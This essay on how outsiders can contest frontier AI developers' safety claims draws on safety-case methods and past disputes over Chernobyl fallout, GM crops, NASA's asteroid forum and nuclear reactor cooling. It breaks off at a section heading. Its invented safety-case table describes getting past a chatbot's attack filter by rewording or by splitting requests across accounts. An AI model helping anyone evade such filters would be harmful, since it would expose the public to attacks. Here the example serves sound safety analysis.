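# How the public can challenge AI developers' safety claims: evidence from past technology disputes

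## What a safety claim is, and why more information does not settle disputes about it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety claims, which are statements that the risk from a system is acceptably low for a stated use. In a public challenge, people who neither work for the developer nor owe their role to it contest such a claim through a process that can oblige someone to respond, such as a regulator's hearing or a lawsuit. Nuclear power, medicine and farming have seen decades of disputes over official and corporate safety claims. AI has seen far fewer, so most of the evidence on how public challenges succeed or fail comes from other technologies.

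The companies in question are frontier AI developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for organisations that design and train complete general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. This covers a handful of firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not the many more companies that build products on these firms' models.

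### How a safety case works

A developer can back its claim with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Other industries, including aircraft and car manufacturing, have since adopted it.

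Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope sets out which system the case covers, who may use it and for how long. The objective defines "safe enough", often as a limit on the probability of some harm. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims and give reasons why the evidence supports them. The evidence can be test results, expert judgements or records of how the company works. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until persuaded otherwise by the case. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

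In this invented example, a company wants to offer a new chatbot to the public for one year. It accepts that the underlying model could help someone attack a water-treatment plant, and it relies on a filter to block requests for such help. The right-hand column lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step, a piece of evidence or the conclusion.

| Part of the case | What the company writes | A possible defeater |
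|---|---|---|
| Top claim | For one year of public use, the yearly chance that the chatbot contributes to an attack killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million | Attackers have already used a similar chatbot, with a similar filter, against a plant |
| Supporting claim | The filter blocks requests for help with attacking a plant | An outside researcher finds a wording that gets past the filter |
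| Evidence | Hired testers made 200 attempts to get past the filter, and all of them failed | The testers had never worked in a plant, so their requests looked unlike a real attacker's |
| Inference | If the filter stops the testers, it will stop attackers | An attacker could split the job into harmless-looking maintenance questions and spread them over several accounts |

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the standard names for these objections. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as the wording that gets past the filter. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as the testers' inexperience does. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference, as the split-up questions do, because the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound.

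Even if the 200 failed attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, they would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, a thousand real attempts would include about fifteen successes. To get from there to one in ten million a year, the company has to estimate how many people would try, how many of those would manage an attack with the help they got, and how many people would die. Much of the company's case depends on those estimates, which testing the filter cannot provide.

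Specialists in safety cases treat defeaters as a normal part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for them to an engineer's search for hazards, and recommends it as a remedy for confirmation bias. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how the most common notation for safety cases formally marks challenges and defeated arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) asks authors to write down their reasons, especially when they dismiss a defeater, so that a reviewer can check them.

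The person who raises a defeater does not have to be an insider. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside experts found important gaps in a Google DeepMind safety case. A challenger could go further and write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. But Buhl and colleagues warn that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes them harder for third parties to scrutinise than a plain list of rules.

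### Facts and judgements of value

Some questions in the invented case are factual, such as whether the filter blocks a given request and whether real attackers write like the hired testers. The answers may be hard to get, but more testing and disclosure can narrow disagreement about them.

No experiment could show that the objective sets the right probability, one in ten million a year, or that it should count deaths only when a single event kills at least a thousand people. Buhl and colleagues use the same probability and death toll in their own illustration. The objective can miss harms that are much larger on average but spread across separate events. An event that kills exactly a thousand people, with a one in ten million chance of happening each year, causes an average of one ten-thousandth of a death a year. A chatbot that contributed to ten separate deaths every year would do a hundred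 thousand times worse on that measure and still meet the objective, because no single event killed a thousand people.

People can also disagree about who should bear the risk. In the example, it falls on people who drink the water, many of whom will never use the chatbot, while the benefits go to subscribers and shareholders. A resident could accept every number in the safety case and still object to how the risks and benefits are divided.

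Engineers have long known that someone must make this kind of choice. Feakins and colleagues describe the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator may stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Deciding what is disproportionate means judging how much to spend on other people's safety. They say that regulators, users, developers and others affected need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, and they ask who decides which harms count. One influential framework for frontier AI safety cases counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so it would exclude psychological harm from a chatbot that flatters its users. Buhl and colleagues expect regulators to set a safety case's objective where regulation exists, but developers can also choose their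 own.

### The deficit model and the Cumbrian sheep farmers

In the study of science and society, the deficit model is the assumption that the public doubts experts because it lacks knowledge, so that information will remove the doubt. It treats disputes over safety as purely about facts, which means that explaining the facts better should end them. Wang's *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* traces the model's classical form to the 1960s. In Britain, a Royal Society report gave it new force in 1985 by assuming that people who knew more science would like science more. A House of Lords report recommended dialogue with the public instead in 2000, but the deficit model has survived. In a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 84% called the public's lack of scientific knowledge a major problem for science.

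The best-known evidence against the model comes from sheep farms in Cumbria, in the north of England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills there. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Brian Wynne, 1992), based on long interviews with the farmers, describes what followed. Scientists and ministers first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government abruptly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and gave an assurance that the ban would last about three weeks. When the three weeks were up, it extended the ban indefinitely. Within three months it had cut the restricted zone in Cumbria from about 500 farms to 150, but those 150 were still under restriction when Wynne published, six years later.

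The prediction failed because of the soil. Scientists had based their model of caesium on alkaline clay, which binds the element chemically. On clay, caesium washes into the ground and stays there, so a lamb eats contaminated grass once and then recovers. The fells have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so roots keep taking it up and sheep keep eating it in the grass. Researchers had studied how peat erodes and how deep substances sink into it, but not its chemistry. Nobody in charge recognised the mistake until contamination had stayed high for much of two years.

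The farmers had a different kind of knowledge, about how hill sheep are grazed and what they eat. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. But hill farming is organised around a shortage of valley grass, which one farmer said would "be reduced to a desert in days". One official expected contamination to drop once the sheep were on imported fodder and mentioned straw, which hill sheep do not eat. Scientists fenced sheep into plots on the fellside treated with bentonite, a clay mineral, to test whether it would lock up caesium on the ground. The farmers objected that sheep used to roaming open fell would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

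Scientists told farmers to keep their sheep because levels would soon fall. Some who followed this advice lost money because levels stayed high and they missed the deadline for compensation.

The farmers were only partly right about the source of the caesium. Many suspected that it came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination amid official secrecy. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium pointed clearly to Chernobyl. They later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from there, and the rest from other sources, including old weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Some of the contamination was therefore older, as the farmers suspected, but this does not show that Sellafield was the main source.

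The farmers did want information. They asked the agriculture ministry for measurements of caesium on the high fells from before Chernobyl, which would have tested the official account directly. The ministry sent them a document with only later data, and then older data from the coastal lowlands. Wynne argues that the farmers were judging the scientists on reasonable grounds, namely whether their predictions came true, whether they admitted mistakes, and whether they took notice of what other people knew. More reassurance from the same people could do little to address these concerns. The failed predictions are on record, but the study covers a single case and relies on the farmers' own accounts, so it can't show how often public distrust has such good grounds.

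### Old explanations in new forms

Wynne later came to think that institutions had given up the deficit model in name only. *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (Wynne, 2006) lists five versions of it used since about 1990. In the original, the public lacks scientific knowledge. In the others, it lacks trust, does not understand that science cannot offer certainty, does not appreciate that "real" science is not responsible for its applications, or does not know the benefits. Each version blames the public, so nobody has to ask whether the institution's own conduct is part of the problem.

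Wynne's example of the certainty version is Robert May, who wrote as chief scientific adviser to the British government that the public was wrong to expect that life can be free of risk. Wynne says this public expectation is largely a myth. In the field studies he cites, people assumed there would be surprises. They wanted officials to admit this, to have a plan for dealing with surprises, and to account for the purposes behind the technology.

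Wynne accepts that people are ignorant of a great deal of science, as everyone is, scientists included, but he argues that ignorance does not explain their opposition. They are often rejecting a value judgement that experts have presented as a scientific result. When officials in the 1970s compared the risks of nuclear power with those of driving a car, they counted deaths from the routine emissions of power stations but left out long-lived waste, uranium mining and the spread of weapons. They treated people who worried about those things as having misperceived the risk. A frontier AI developer would be doing much the same if it responded to an objection to its thousand-death threshold by explaining its tests more clearly.

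Critics have asked whether anyone really held the model or whether it was only a convenient target. Nerlich (2017) reasonably asked who had originally held it, and on what evidence scholars had attributed it to them. The 2014 survey helps answer part of that question for the present day, but a scientist may think public ignorance is a serious problem without believing that facts alone would remove distrust.

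Survey research challenges this argument more directly. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, found that knowledge was clearly important in shaping attitudes to science, although it interacted with other influences in complicated ways. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, accepted the attack on the deficit model as a criticism of experts' common sense, but thought critics were wrong to treat survey research as part of the same error. However, Wang cites a 1998 review that found no clear link between scientific literacy and positive attitudes overall, and none at all for controversial subjects.

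These findings can be reconciled. Better-informed people tend to be somewhat more favourable towards science in general, and knowledge does have some effect. But this tendency is weak evidence of how a farmer who thinks a ministry got a prediction wrong would respond to more information. The surveys do not show that informing the opponents of a specific project will win them over, as an institution relying on the deficit model must assume.

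### When experience counts as expertise

Collins and Evans raised a different objection in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They accept Wynne's facts but dispute the lesson that many readers drew from them. They argue that the Cumbrian farmers were a small group of experts without formal qualifications, rather than lay people, and that their knowledge of sheep on those hills was as specialized as any scientist's. On this view, the affair involved two groups of experts, one of which would not listen to the other, and it gives no reason to think that the public at large has technical knowledge to offer.

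They distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise can add something to a field, as the farmers could. People with interactional expertise can hold an informed conversation with those who work in it. On this view, the farmers made no progress partly because neither they nor the scientists could discuss the other's work in terms the other used. An intermediary who understood both might have helped.

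Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to distinguish expertise from rights. If London financiers had bought the sheep farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have gained an owner's stake in the outcome but no expertise in sheep farming. They therefore divide a decision into a technical phase, where contributions should depend on relevant experience, and a political phase, where contributions depend on having a stake.

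They also give cases where the public had too large a part in the technical phase, and viewers without the relevant experience were misled. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train at speed into a flask of the type that carried spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out two features of the test that viewers could not have known to look for. The board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and there were no rails beyond the point of collision that could have pierced the flask. That December American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel designed to resist fire. Viewers saw a blaze and concluded that the fuel had failed, but specialists thought the result was much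 less clear.

Wynne (2008) replied that critics, including Collins and Evans, had misread him. He asked whether the real issue was expertise at all, or the concerns and meanings that people bring to a question. The two-phase scheme does not fully answer this, because somebody has to decide which questions are technical before experts can take charge of them. In the nuclear debates, that decision excluded most of the public's concerns.

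A safety case can draw on both positions. In the invented example, people who run water-treatment plants could identify which ordinary maintenance questions might help someone do harm. This is contributory expertise, which a company's own testers may well lack. Most residents downstream lack it too, but they don't need it to object to a one-in-ten-million risk that somebody else chose for them. Reviewers will miss that objection if they admit only technical ones, and they will not find the flaw in the filter through an opinion poll.

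Participatory technology assessment is an established way to involve people without technical expertise. Lay people or affected groups assess a technology through organised deliberation to inform a decision. In one form, the consensus conference, a small lay panel questions experts in public and writes its own report. In *Discriminating Citizens*, Evans and Plows want both expert criticism and the views of ordinary citizens, but doubt that the same forum or the same people can supply both. If nobody has to respond to the panel's report, the exercise may be worthwhile as consultation, but it is not a public challenge.

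### How to tell whether a challenge changed anything

Participation is easy to count and influence is not. Organisers can report how many people came to a meeting, and campaigners can point to a later decision they like. Neither establishes that the public altered a technical decision, meaning a choice about design, testing, operating limits, thresholds or release, as distinct from general policy or public attitudes. Four questions make the test harder to pass:

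1. Was a specific technical decision still open? If the design was already fixed, a challenge could affect only how the decision-makers presented it.
2. Did the challengers ask for something the decision-makers did not already intend? Agreement with an existing plan can look like influence afterwards.
3. Does the record trace the change to them? Rulings, minutes, successive drafts and decision-makers' own accounts are good evidence. The mere fact that a change came after a protest is weak evidence.
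4. Would it probably have happened anyway? An accident, a budget cut or a new finding by the institution's own scientists might have produced the same result.

The answer to the last one is always partly a guess, since nobody can rerun history without the challengers.

The Cumbrian farmers show that people can be right and still have little influence. They objected to the bentonite plots while the design of the experiment was still open, and they wanted something the scientists did not intend. Collins and Evans could not tell whether the farmers' advice ever entered the official discussion. Wynne does not credit the farmers with finding the error about the soil; some ecologists told him that they had warned the government at the time and that it had ignored them. The scientists gave up on the plots because penned sheep lose condition, which would have happened even if no farmer had spoken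 up.

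## Citizen panels advising governments: Denmark, Britain's GM debate and NASA's asteroid forum

The Cumbrian farmers had no formal way to put their objections to the scientists running the experiment. Participatory technology assessment gives citizens a formal hearing, and its best-known form is the consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, then an agency serving the Danish parliament, developed this format in the late 1980s, and by 2010 organisers in at least 16 other countries had used it.

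### How a consensus conference works

The board first chose a subject that parliament would soon have to debate. According to *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010), the board looked for subjects broader than the toxicity of a single chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. The safety of one product would usually have been too narrow. A steering committee then oversaw the preparations. Its members might be a university scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and one of the board's staff.

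The board recruited each panel by advertising in newspapers or writing to a random sample of 2,000 people. Volunteers sent in a page about themselves and why they wanted to take part. From the 100 to 200 who replied, the board picked about 15 who roughly reflected the make-up of the population. Panels included factory workers, homemakers and garbage collectors as well as graduates, though all of them had been interested enough to apply. Members could not have significant knowledge of the subject or a special interest in it. This rule kept lobbyists out, but it would also have excluded the Cumbrian farmers from a panel on sheep and fallout.

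The panel met for two preparatory weekends. At the first, a neutral facilitator helped members discuss a background paper that the board had commissioned from experts and the steering committee had checked. Members then began to draft the questions they wanted answered. The board chose experts to fit those questions, including ethicists, social scientists and representatives of unions, industry and environmental groups as well as technical specialists. At the second weekend, the panel read more and refined its questions. The experts then prepared short answers in plain language.

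The conference took place over four days in the parliament building, with journalists, politicians and members of the public watching. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second, the panel cross-examined the experts, concentrating on gaps and disagreements. The experts then left, and the panel spent the rest of that day and all of the next writing its report, including any points on which members could not agree. On the last day, the experts could correct outright factual errors but could not comment on anything else. The panel then presented the report at a national press conference.

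This procedure let the lay panel decide what to ask and what to write in its report. The board still decided the subject and who sat on the panel, and parliament could ignore the report because it was only advisory.

The reports, typically 15 to 30 pages long, could distinguish carefully between risks. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals worried that such animals, if released into the wild, might displace wild species or pass on unwanted traits. But it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in a fenced field. It also objected to patents on animals because it thought they would encourage people to treat animals as mere objects. The panel's fifteen members had no relevant training, but they separated their judgements about hazards from their objection to patents, which was about values.

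### What the Danish panels changed

Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing three decisions by the Danish parliament. Parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned the irradiation of food except for dry spices. The irradiation rule comes closest to a technical decision, since it limited the technology's uses. The screening decision concerned employment and insurance law, and the one on animals concerned what research the state would pay for.

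In one case, a panel may also have influenced a developer directly, without any law. In the early 1990s the Danish biotechnology firm Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy after a panel condemned engineering animals to withstand factory farming but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. However, Sclove does not name a project that the company dropped or redesigned. Novo Nordisk also made medicines, so it had its own reasons to prefer medical research.

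The Danish cases do well on the first of the four questions, because the board picked subjects that parliament was about to decide on. The evidence on the other three is thin. Sclove lists what parliament did after the conferences but not what its members had intended beforehand, and does not trace the wording of any law back to a panel. Another researcher, Simon Joss, interviewed Danish politicians and found that they valued the conferences. Several took panel reports down from their office shelves to show him. Sclove is also an advocate, who brought the method to the United States and wrote the 2010 report to argue for a new American body that would use it. The panels plausibly affected Danish law, but this evidence is not enough to establish that they did.

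The effect on public discussion is easier to see. The board paid for more than 600 local debates on biotechnology, and by 1995 about 35% of Danes were familiar with consensus conferences. A 1991 European Commission study found that Danes were more likely than people in other European countries to understand and support their country's biotechnology policy. The debates may have caused this, or Danes may already have trusted their government more.

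A group of European technology assessment institutes, including the Danish board, later tried to classify these effects. Their project, TAMI, appeared as a book from the Europäische Akademie (2004) and was partly a response to the question of whether their work was worth the public money. They divided impact into raising knowledge, forming attitudes or opinions, and initiating action. A politician who keeps a panel's report on the shelf may have gained knowledge, and a Dane who came to support the national policy had formed an opinion. Only the action category can include a change to a technical decision, but it also covers smaller steps, such as requesting another study.

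### The same technology with and without a panel

Most comparisons of citizen panels mix different technologies and decades, but a European research project called CIT-PART followed a single technology, xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs, tissues or cells into people). It covered nine countries, the European Commission, the Holy See and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the 1990s many doctors hoped that pig organs would soon make up for the shortage of human ones. The main safety worry was that an animal virus might infect a patient and then spread, putting people at risk who had never agreed to the operation.

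According to *Decision-making on Complex and Sensitive Issues* (Lang and Griessler, 2013), researchers told a workshop in Brussels that only Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland had held full citizen deliberations. Denmark, the home of the consensus conference, had relied on experts. Janus Hansen, who presented the findings on politics, said the team had compared conditions and outcomes across the cases but found it impossible to establish any direct effects on policy. In some cases politicians had made their decisions before the citizens finished.

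The outcomes give little sign that panels made a difference. The Netherlands, which had a panel, and Sweden, which did not, both ended up with a formal or informal halt to trials on patients. Switzerland, which had a panel, and Britain, which did not, both allowed research under permit. With only three panels, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect, but a large and consistent one should have shown up.

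Anne Loeber, another member of the team, thought the panels had run in parallel to the real policy process. Early reports from the OECD and others had already defined xenotransplantation as a medical and economic matter, and the panels did not change that definition. The Dutch organisers had set out to inform a public that knew nothing about the subject, so a small group of committed opponents found it very hard to get their views acknowledged. In some countries, patient groups deliberately stayed away from the formal exercise.

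Sergio Bellucci defended the Swiss panel, which his organisation, TA-Swiss, had run for the Swiss parliament. He pointed out that members of parliament had often referred to its paper when they debated the transplantation law. This is good evidence that they noticed the paper, but about ten years passed between TA-Swiss's first study and the law taking effect, and many other people gave advice during that time.

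### Hennen's defence

Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, concedes that citizen panels' direct influence on political decisions is "usually minimal and hardly apparent". But he says the same is true of independent scientific advice. Politicians hear from parties, lobbyists, officials and scientists, and it is rarely possible to trace one piece of advice through to a vote. Independent advice also tends to complicate decisions, while politicians usually want support for a position. Hennen therefore thinks it unfair to hold citizens to a higher standard than experts. He proposes looking for resonance, meaning whether people in the political debate take up what a panel said.

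His deeper reason for wanting panels is an idea he takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that neither politicians nor experts can properly settle technological questions without the public. If politicians choose the goals and ask scientists only for the means, nobody tests the goals against what is known. If experts settle everything as a matter of fact, they bring in values that nobody has discussed. On this view, public participation is part of good advice, so a panel can be worth holding even when it is hard to identify anything it changed.

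Hennen also draws on EUROPTA, a European comparison of 16 participatory exercises, to explain when panels get noticed. The state of the debate and the organiser's connection to power mattered most. Panels had a fair chance of being noticed when politicians and interest groups were still looking for ideas, but little chance when the main parties had taken firm positions and a decision was close. Exercises that academics ran on their own initiative got little response, while those run by the Danish board and its Dutch counterpart, the Rathenau Institute, did better because parliament expected to hear from them. Hennen complains that critics have often studied exercises with unclear assignments and no connection to power, then drawn conclusions about all participatory exercises.

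This is a reasonable defence of panels as a form of advice, but it is less help to anyone who wants to contest a safety claim. Although scientific advisers may also struggle to show their influence, a developer usually needs its own experts to build the product, and it does not need a citizen panel. Timing is also a problem, because a frontier AI developer typically presents a safety case when it already has a system and wants to use it. By then it has a firm position and a decision is close, and Hennen found that panels get the least attention under those conditions.

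An official connection can also end. At the Brussels workshop in June 2012, Hansen reported that the Danish parliament was about to close the Board of Technology to save money. A private foundation took over its work but did not keep the board's place in the parliamentary system.

### Britain's GM Nation? debate

In 2003 the British government held a far larger exercise, a public debate called GM Nation?, on whether farmers should be allowed to grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An official advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, had recommended the debate, and its chairman, Malcolm Grant, led the independent board that ran it. The government promised to respond publicly to the board's report, a guarantee Danish panels did not have.

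Britain's GM debate had two parts. For about six weeks in June and July, anyone could go to an open meeting or fill in a feedback form. The board held six large regional events, and councils, campaign groups and others held several hundred local meetings. About 37,000 people sent in forms. Meanwhile, researchers recruited 77 people for ten small discussion groups, leaving out anyone already active in the GM dispute. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members looked into the subject on their own in between.

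Most people who came to the open meetings were hostile to GM crops, and more than half of those who filled in forms never wanted to see them grown in Britain. Members of the small groups were much less certain at first. As they learned more, they became more willing to believe that the technology could have some benefits, for example in medicine or for poorer countries, but they also became more worried about the risks. Few wanted the government to go ahead soon. Grant's board concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject. The deficit model predicts the opposite, although 77 people over a fortnight provide only limited evidence against it.

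The official evaluators, a university team that included Tom Horlick-Jones and Nick Pidgeon, were more cautious. They found that the open meetings had attracted people with strong existing views who did not represent the population. In their own national survey that summer, 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and about half took neither side. They agreed that the public was uneasy, but thought the open part of the debate had exaggerated how hostile it was. They also criticised how little time and money the organisers had. The meetings finished before the government published its scientific review and the results of its crop trials, so participants could not discuss the most important new evidence.

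Those trials influenced the decision more. For several years scientists had compared wildlife in conventional fields with wildlife in fields of GM crops that tolerate particular weedkillers. In October 2003 they reported that GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for many plants and insects than conventional crops, and that GM maize was better. The following March the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told parliament that there was no scientific case for banning all GM crops. She said Britain would oppose growing the beet and rape as the trials had managed them, but would accept the maize subject to conditions. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

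The government had not yet decided when the debate took place, although European law at the time limited its choices. A government could refuse a crop because of evidence of harm to health or the environment, but not because voters disliked it. Many participants clearly wanted a ban or a long delay, which the government did not intend and did not impose. Its decision on each crop followed the trial results, and would very probably have been the same without the public meetings.

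The debate may have had more effect on the terms for growing GM crops. Beckett promised measures to keep GM and other crops apart, and said the GM industry, not taxpayers, should fund any compensation for farmers who suffered losses from contamination. Participants had often complained about contamination, but the advisory commission was pressing for similar measures, so it is hard to say how much influence the public had.

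### NASA's asteroid forum

NASA put a much narrower engineering question to citizens. It was planning an Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would bring a rock into orbit around the moon for astronauts to visit. *NASA Delays Asteroid Redirect Mission Concept Selection until 2015* (Davis, 2014) describes two competing designs. In Option A, the baseline plan, the spacecraft would close an inflatable bag around an entire small asteroid. In Option B, it would land on an asteroid 100 to 500 metres wide and pick a boulder off the surface. NASA expected either option to cost less than $1.25 billion, excluding the rocket, and Option B to cost about $100 million more than Option A.

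The organisers came from ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups of the kind that Sclove's report had called for. In 2013 they answered a general request from NASA for ideas by offering to run a public forum for under $200,000. Farooque, who coordinated ECAST, and Kessler, who ran the NASA programme that took up the offer, describe the project in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (2023). The organisers had planned to hold the forum in December 2014, but NASA's leaders asked them to hold it a month earlier so that the results would be ready before the agency chose between the two designs.

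The one-day forums in November drew 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that the organisers recruited people to match each state's population and limited the number of space professionals and enthusiasts. Participants sat in groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator. They watched short films, discussed the choices and put technical questions to NASA experts. They talked about the redirect mission, how to detect asteroids, how to stop one from hitting the Earth, and how to get people to Mars.

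| Site | People who voted on the mission | Option A (whole asteroid) | Option B (boulder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 86 | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| Phoenix | 93 | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| Both | 179 | 24% | 76% |

Groups that favoured Option B thought it gave NASA more control over which asteroid to visit, relied on proven technology and would be more useful for defending the Earth. Groups that favoured Option A thought it less risky. The votes in Boston and Phoenix differed by 28 percentage points, and Tomblin and colleagues warn against treating the combined vote as American public opinion.

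The organisers sent NASA their interim results on 1 December, and agency analysts briefed the mission's managers on 10 December. Robert Lightfoot, the senior official who had to choose, met the two design teams on 16 December and announced the next day that he needed more information. NASA announced on 25 March 2015 that it had chosen Option B.

### Did the forum change NASA's choice?

The timing is consistent with the forum having influenced the decision, but Lightfoot gave other reasons for choosing Option B. SpaceNews reported three of them. The technology for landing on an asteroid and gripping a boulder would be useful on later missions to other planets. A large asteroid should have many boulders to choose from, whereas astronomers had found few small asteroids suitable for Option A. Possible foreign partners were far more interested in Option B. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA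 Chooses Plucky Option B for Asteroid Redirect Mission*, he also mentioned defending the Earth, because the spacecraft could test whether its own slight gravity would shift a large asteroid. NASA could have identified all of these reasons without a public forum.

Several of them match what the participants had said. NASA may have listened, but both groups could equally have reached the same sensible conclusion from the same facts, especially as NASA had supplied expertise and background material for the forum.

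It is unclear which option NASA preferred before November 2014. SpaceNews wrote that the agency had seemed to be leaning towards Option B when it postponed the decision, and Davis reports that Lightfoot called Option B more intriguing for future technology but also more complex. Both statements date from mid-December, after the managers had heard how the public voted, so they cannot show that NASA had made up its mind beforehand.

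The best evidence comes from recollections that Farooque and Kessler collected eight years later. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, had expected the public to pick Option B, which he and his colleagues considered the logical choice. He remembered the agency struggling to decide, and said the public's support was not "the deciding factor" but may have been "what pushed it over the threshold". Kessler, however, recalled that the forum's results were not among the criteria for the final decision, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary as additional information.

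These accounts suggest that the forum mostly agreed with a choice for which NASA already had strong reasons, and may have made that choice a little easier. Johnson's remark is the only direct testimony that the forum had a larger effect. He was speaking long after the event, for an article by two people who had helped to create the forum, and the decision was not his. The forum asked for something other than the baseline plan, and officials saw the result before they decided. But no document attributes the choice to the forum, and NASA would probably have picked Option B without it.

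*Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward* (Torres and Fowler, 2022) uses 2019 interviews with five NASA staff to study how the forum's supporters persuaded the rest of the agency to accept it. It does not examine whether the forum affected the decision. The supporters met privately with senior managers one at a time, leaving those they thought most likely to object until last. They publicised the forum quietly to avoid alarming the communications office. One of them described a fear that the public might want something "180 degrees different" from what NASA had already agreed with Congress and the White House.

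That fear helps to explain why the forum did not discuss whether the mission was worth flying, which planetary scientists were arguing about in 2014. After the press reported this dispute in August, some NASA experts stayed away from a planning meeting, and Kessler's team decided to discuss only how to capture an asteroid, not why. The participants therefore had a say in which of two designs to choose, but not in the more controversial decision of whether to build either. They were also not contesting a claim that the mission was safe.

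The government cancelled the Asteroid Initiative in 2017, so no spacecraft collected the boulder. NASA has not repeated the forum. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) describes the many deliberations ECAST later ran for other sponsors. These were also vulnerable to politics. ECAST had designed and scheduled five meetings on nuclear waste for the Department of Energy, but the project was cancelled when a new president took office. Farooque says that other federal science agencies have paid for larger exercises than NASA's but have not used them to inform decisions about their programmes. Kessler attributes NASA's experiment to an unusual combination of a budget, support from senior leaders and a job that allowed him to take the risk.

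## The American hearings of 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling for nuclear reactors

The Danish panels could question experts in public, but they had no right to see anyone's files, and parliament could ignore their reports. American opponents of nuclear power got something much closer to a trial. In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, opened a hearing on its rules for emergency cooling in reactors. The hearing lasted about a year and a half, and the AEC tightened its safety limits at the end.

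### What emergency cooling has to do

In the reactors at issue, ordinary water flows past the uranium fuel and carries off the heat. The fuel sits in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which will eventually melt unless the emergency core cooling system floods the core with water again.

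Emergency cooling has to work before the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel fail. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, takes up oxygen and becomes brittle. If the tubes shatter, the fuel can collapse into a mass that water cannot flow through.

By 1966 the AEC had realised that a melting core might break out of the containment building, so public safety came to depend on emergency cooling. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, describes how little evidence there was that it would work. Nobody had tested such a system in an operating reactor. In late 1970 researchers in Idaho tried a small model with an electrically heated core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

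The result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the computer models that manufacturers used to predict how a real cooling system would perform. It did not show that a real system would fail, because a commercial reactor had a core twelve feet long and several cooling loops, while the test model had only one loop.

Early in 1971, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reported that cladding could become significantly brittle after two minutes at 2500 degrees Fahrenheit, or after 35 minutes at 1950. Manufacturers had said that it would hold as long as it stayed below 2700 degrees.

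The AEC tried to keep these results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, but newspapers reported them in May. In June the AEC issued interim criteria, without a hearing and before its own task force had finished studying the problem. A reactor's owner now had to show by calculation that, after a loss of coolant, the cladding would not exceed 2300 degrees, no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam, and it would cool before it became brittle. The calculation assumed that a pipe had broken and that certain emergency equipment worked as designed. Because of the Idaho tests, it also had to count as lost any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying, a quarter to a third of the supply.

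Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty plant applications under review, people in parts of the country feared power shortages, and the agency wanted to reassure the boards that ruled on licences.

### The challengers and their bargain

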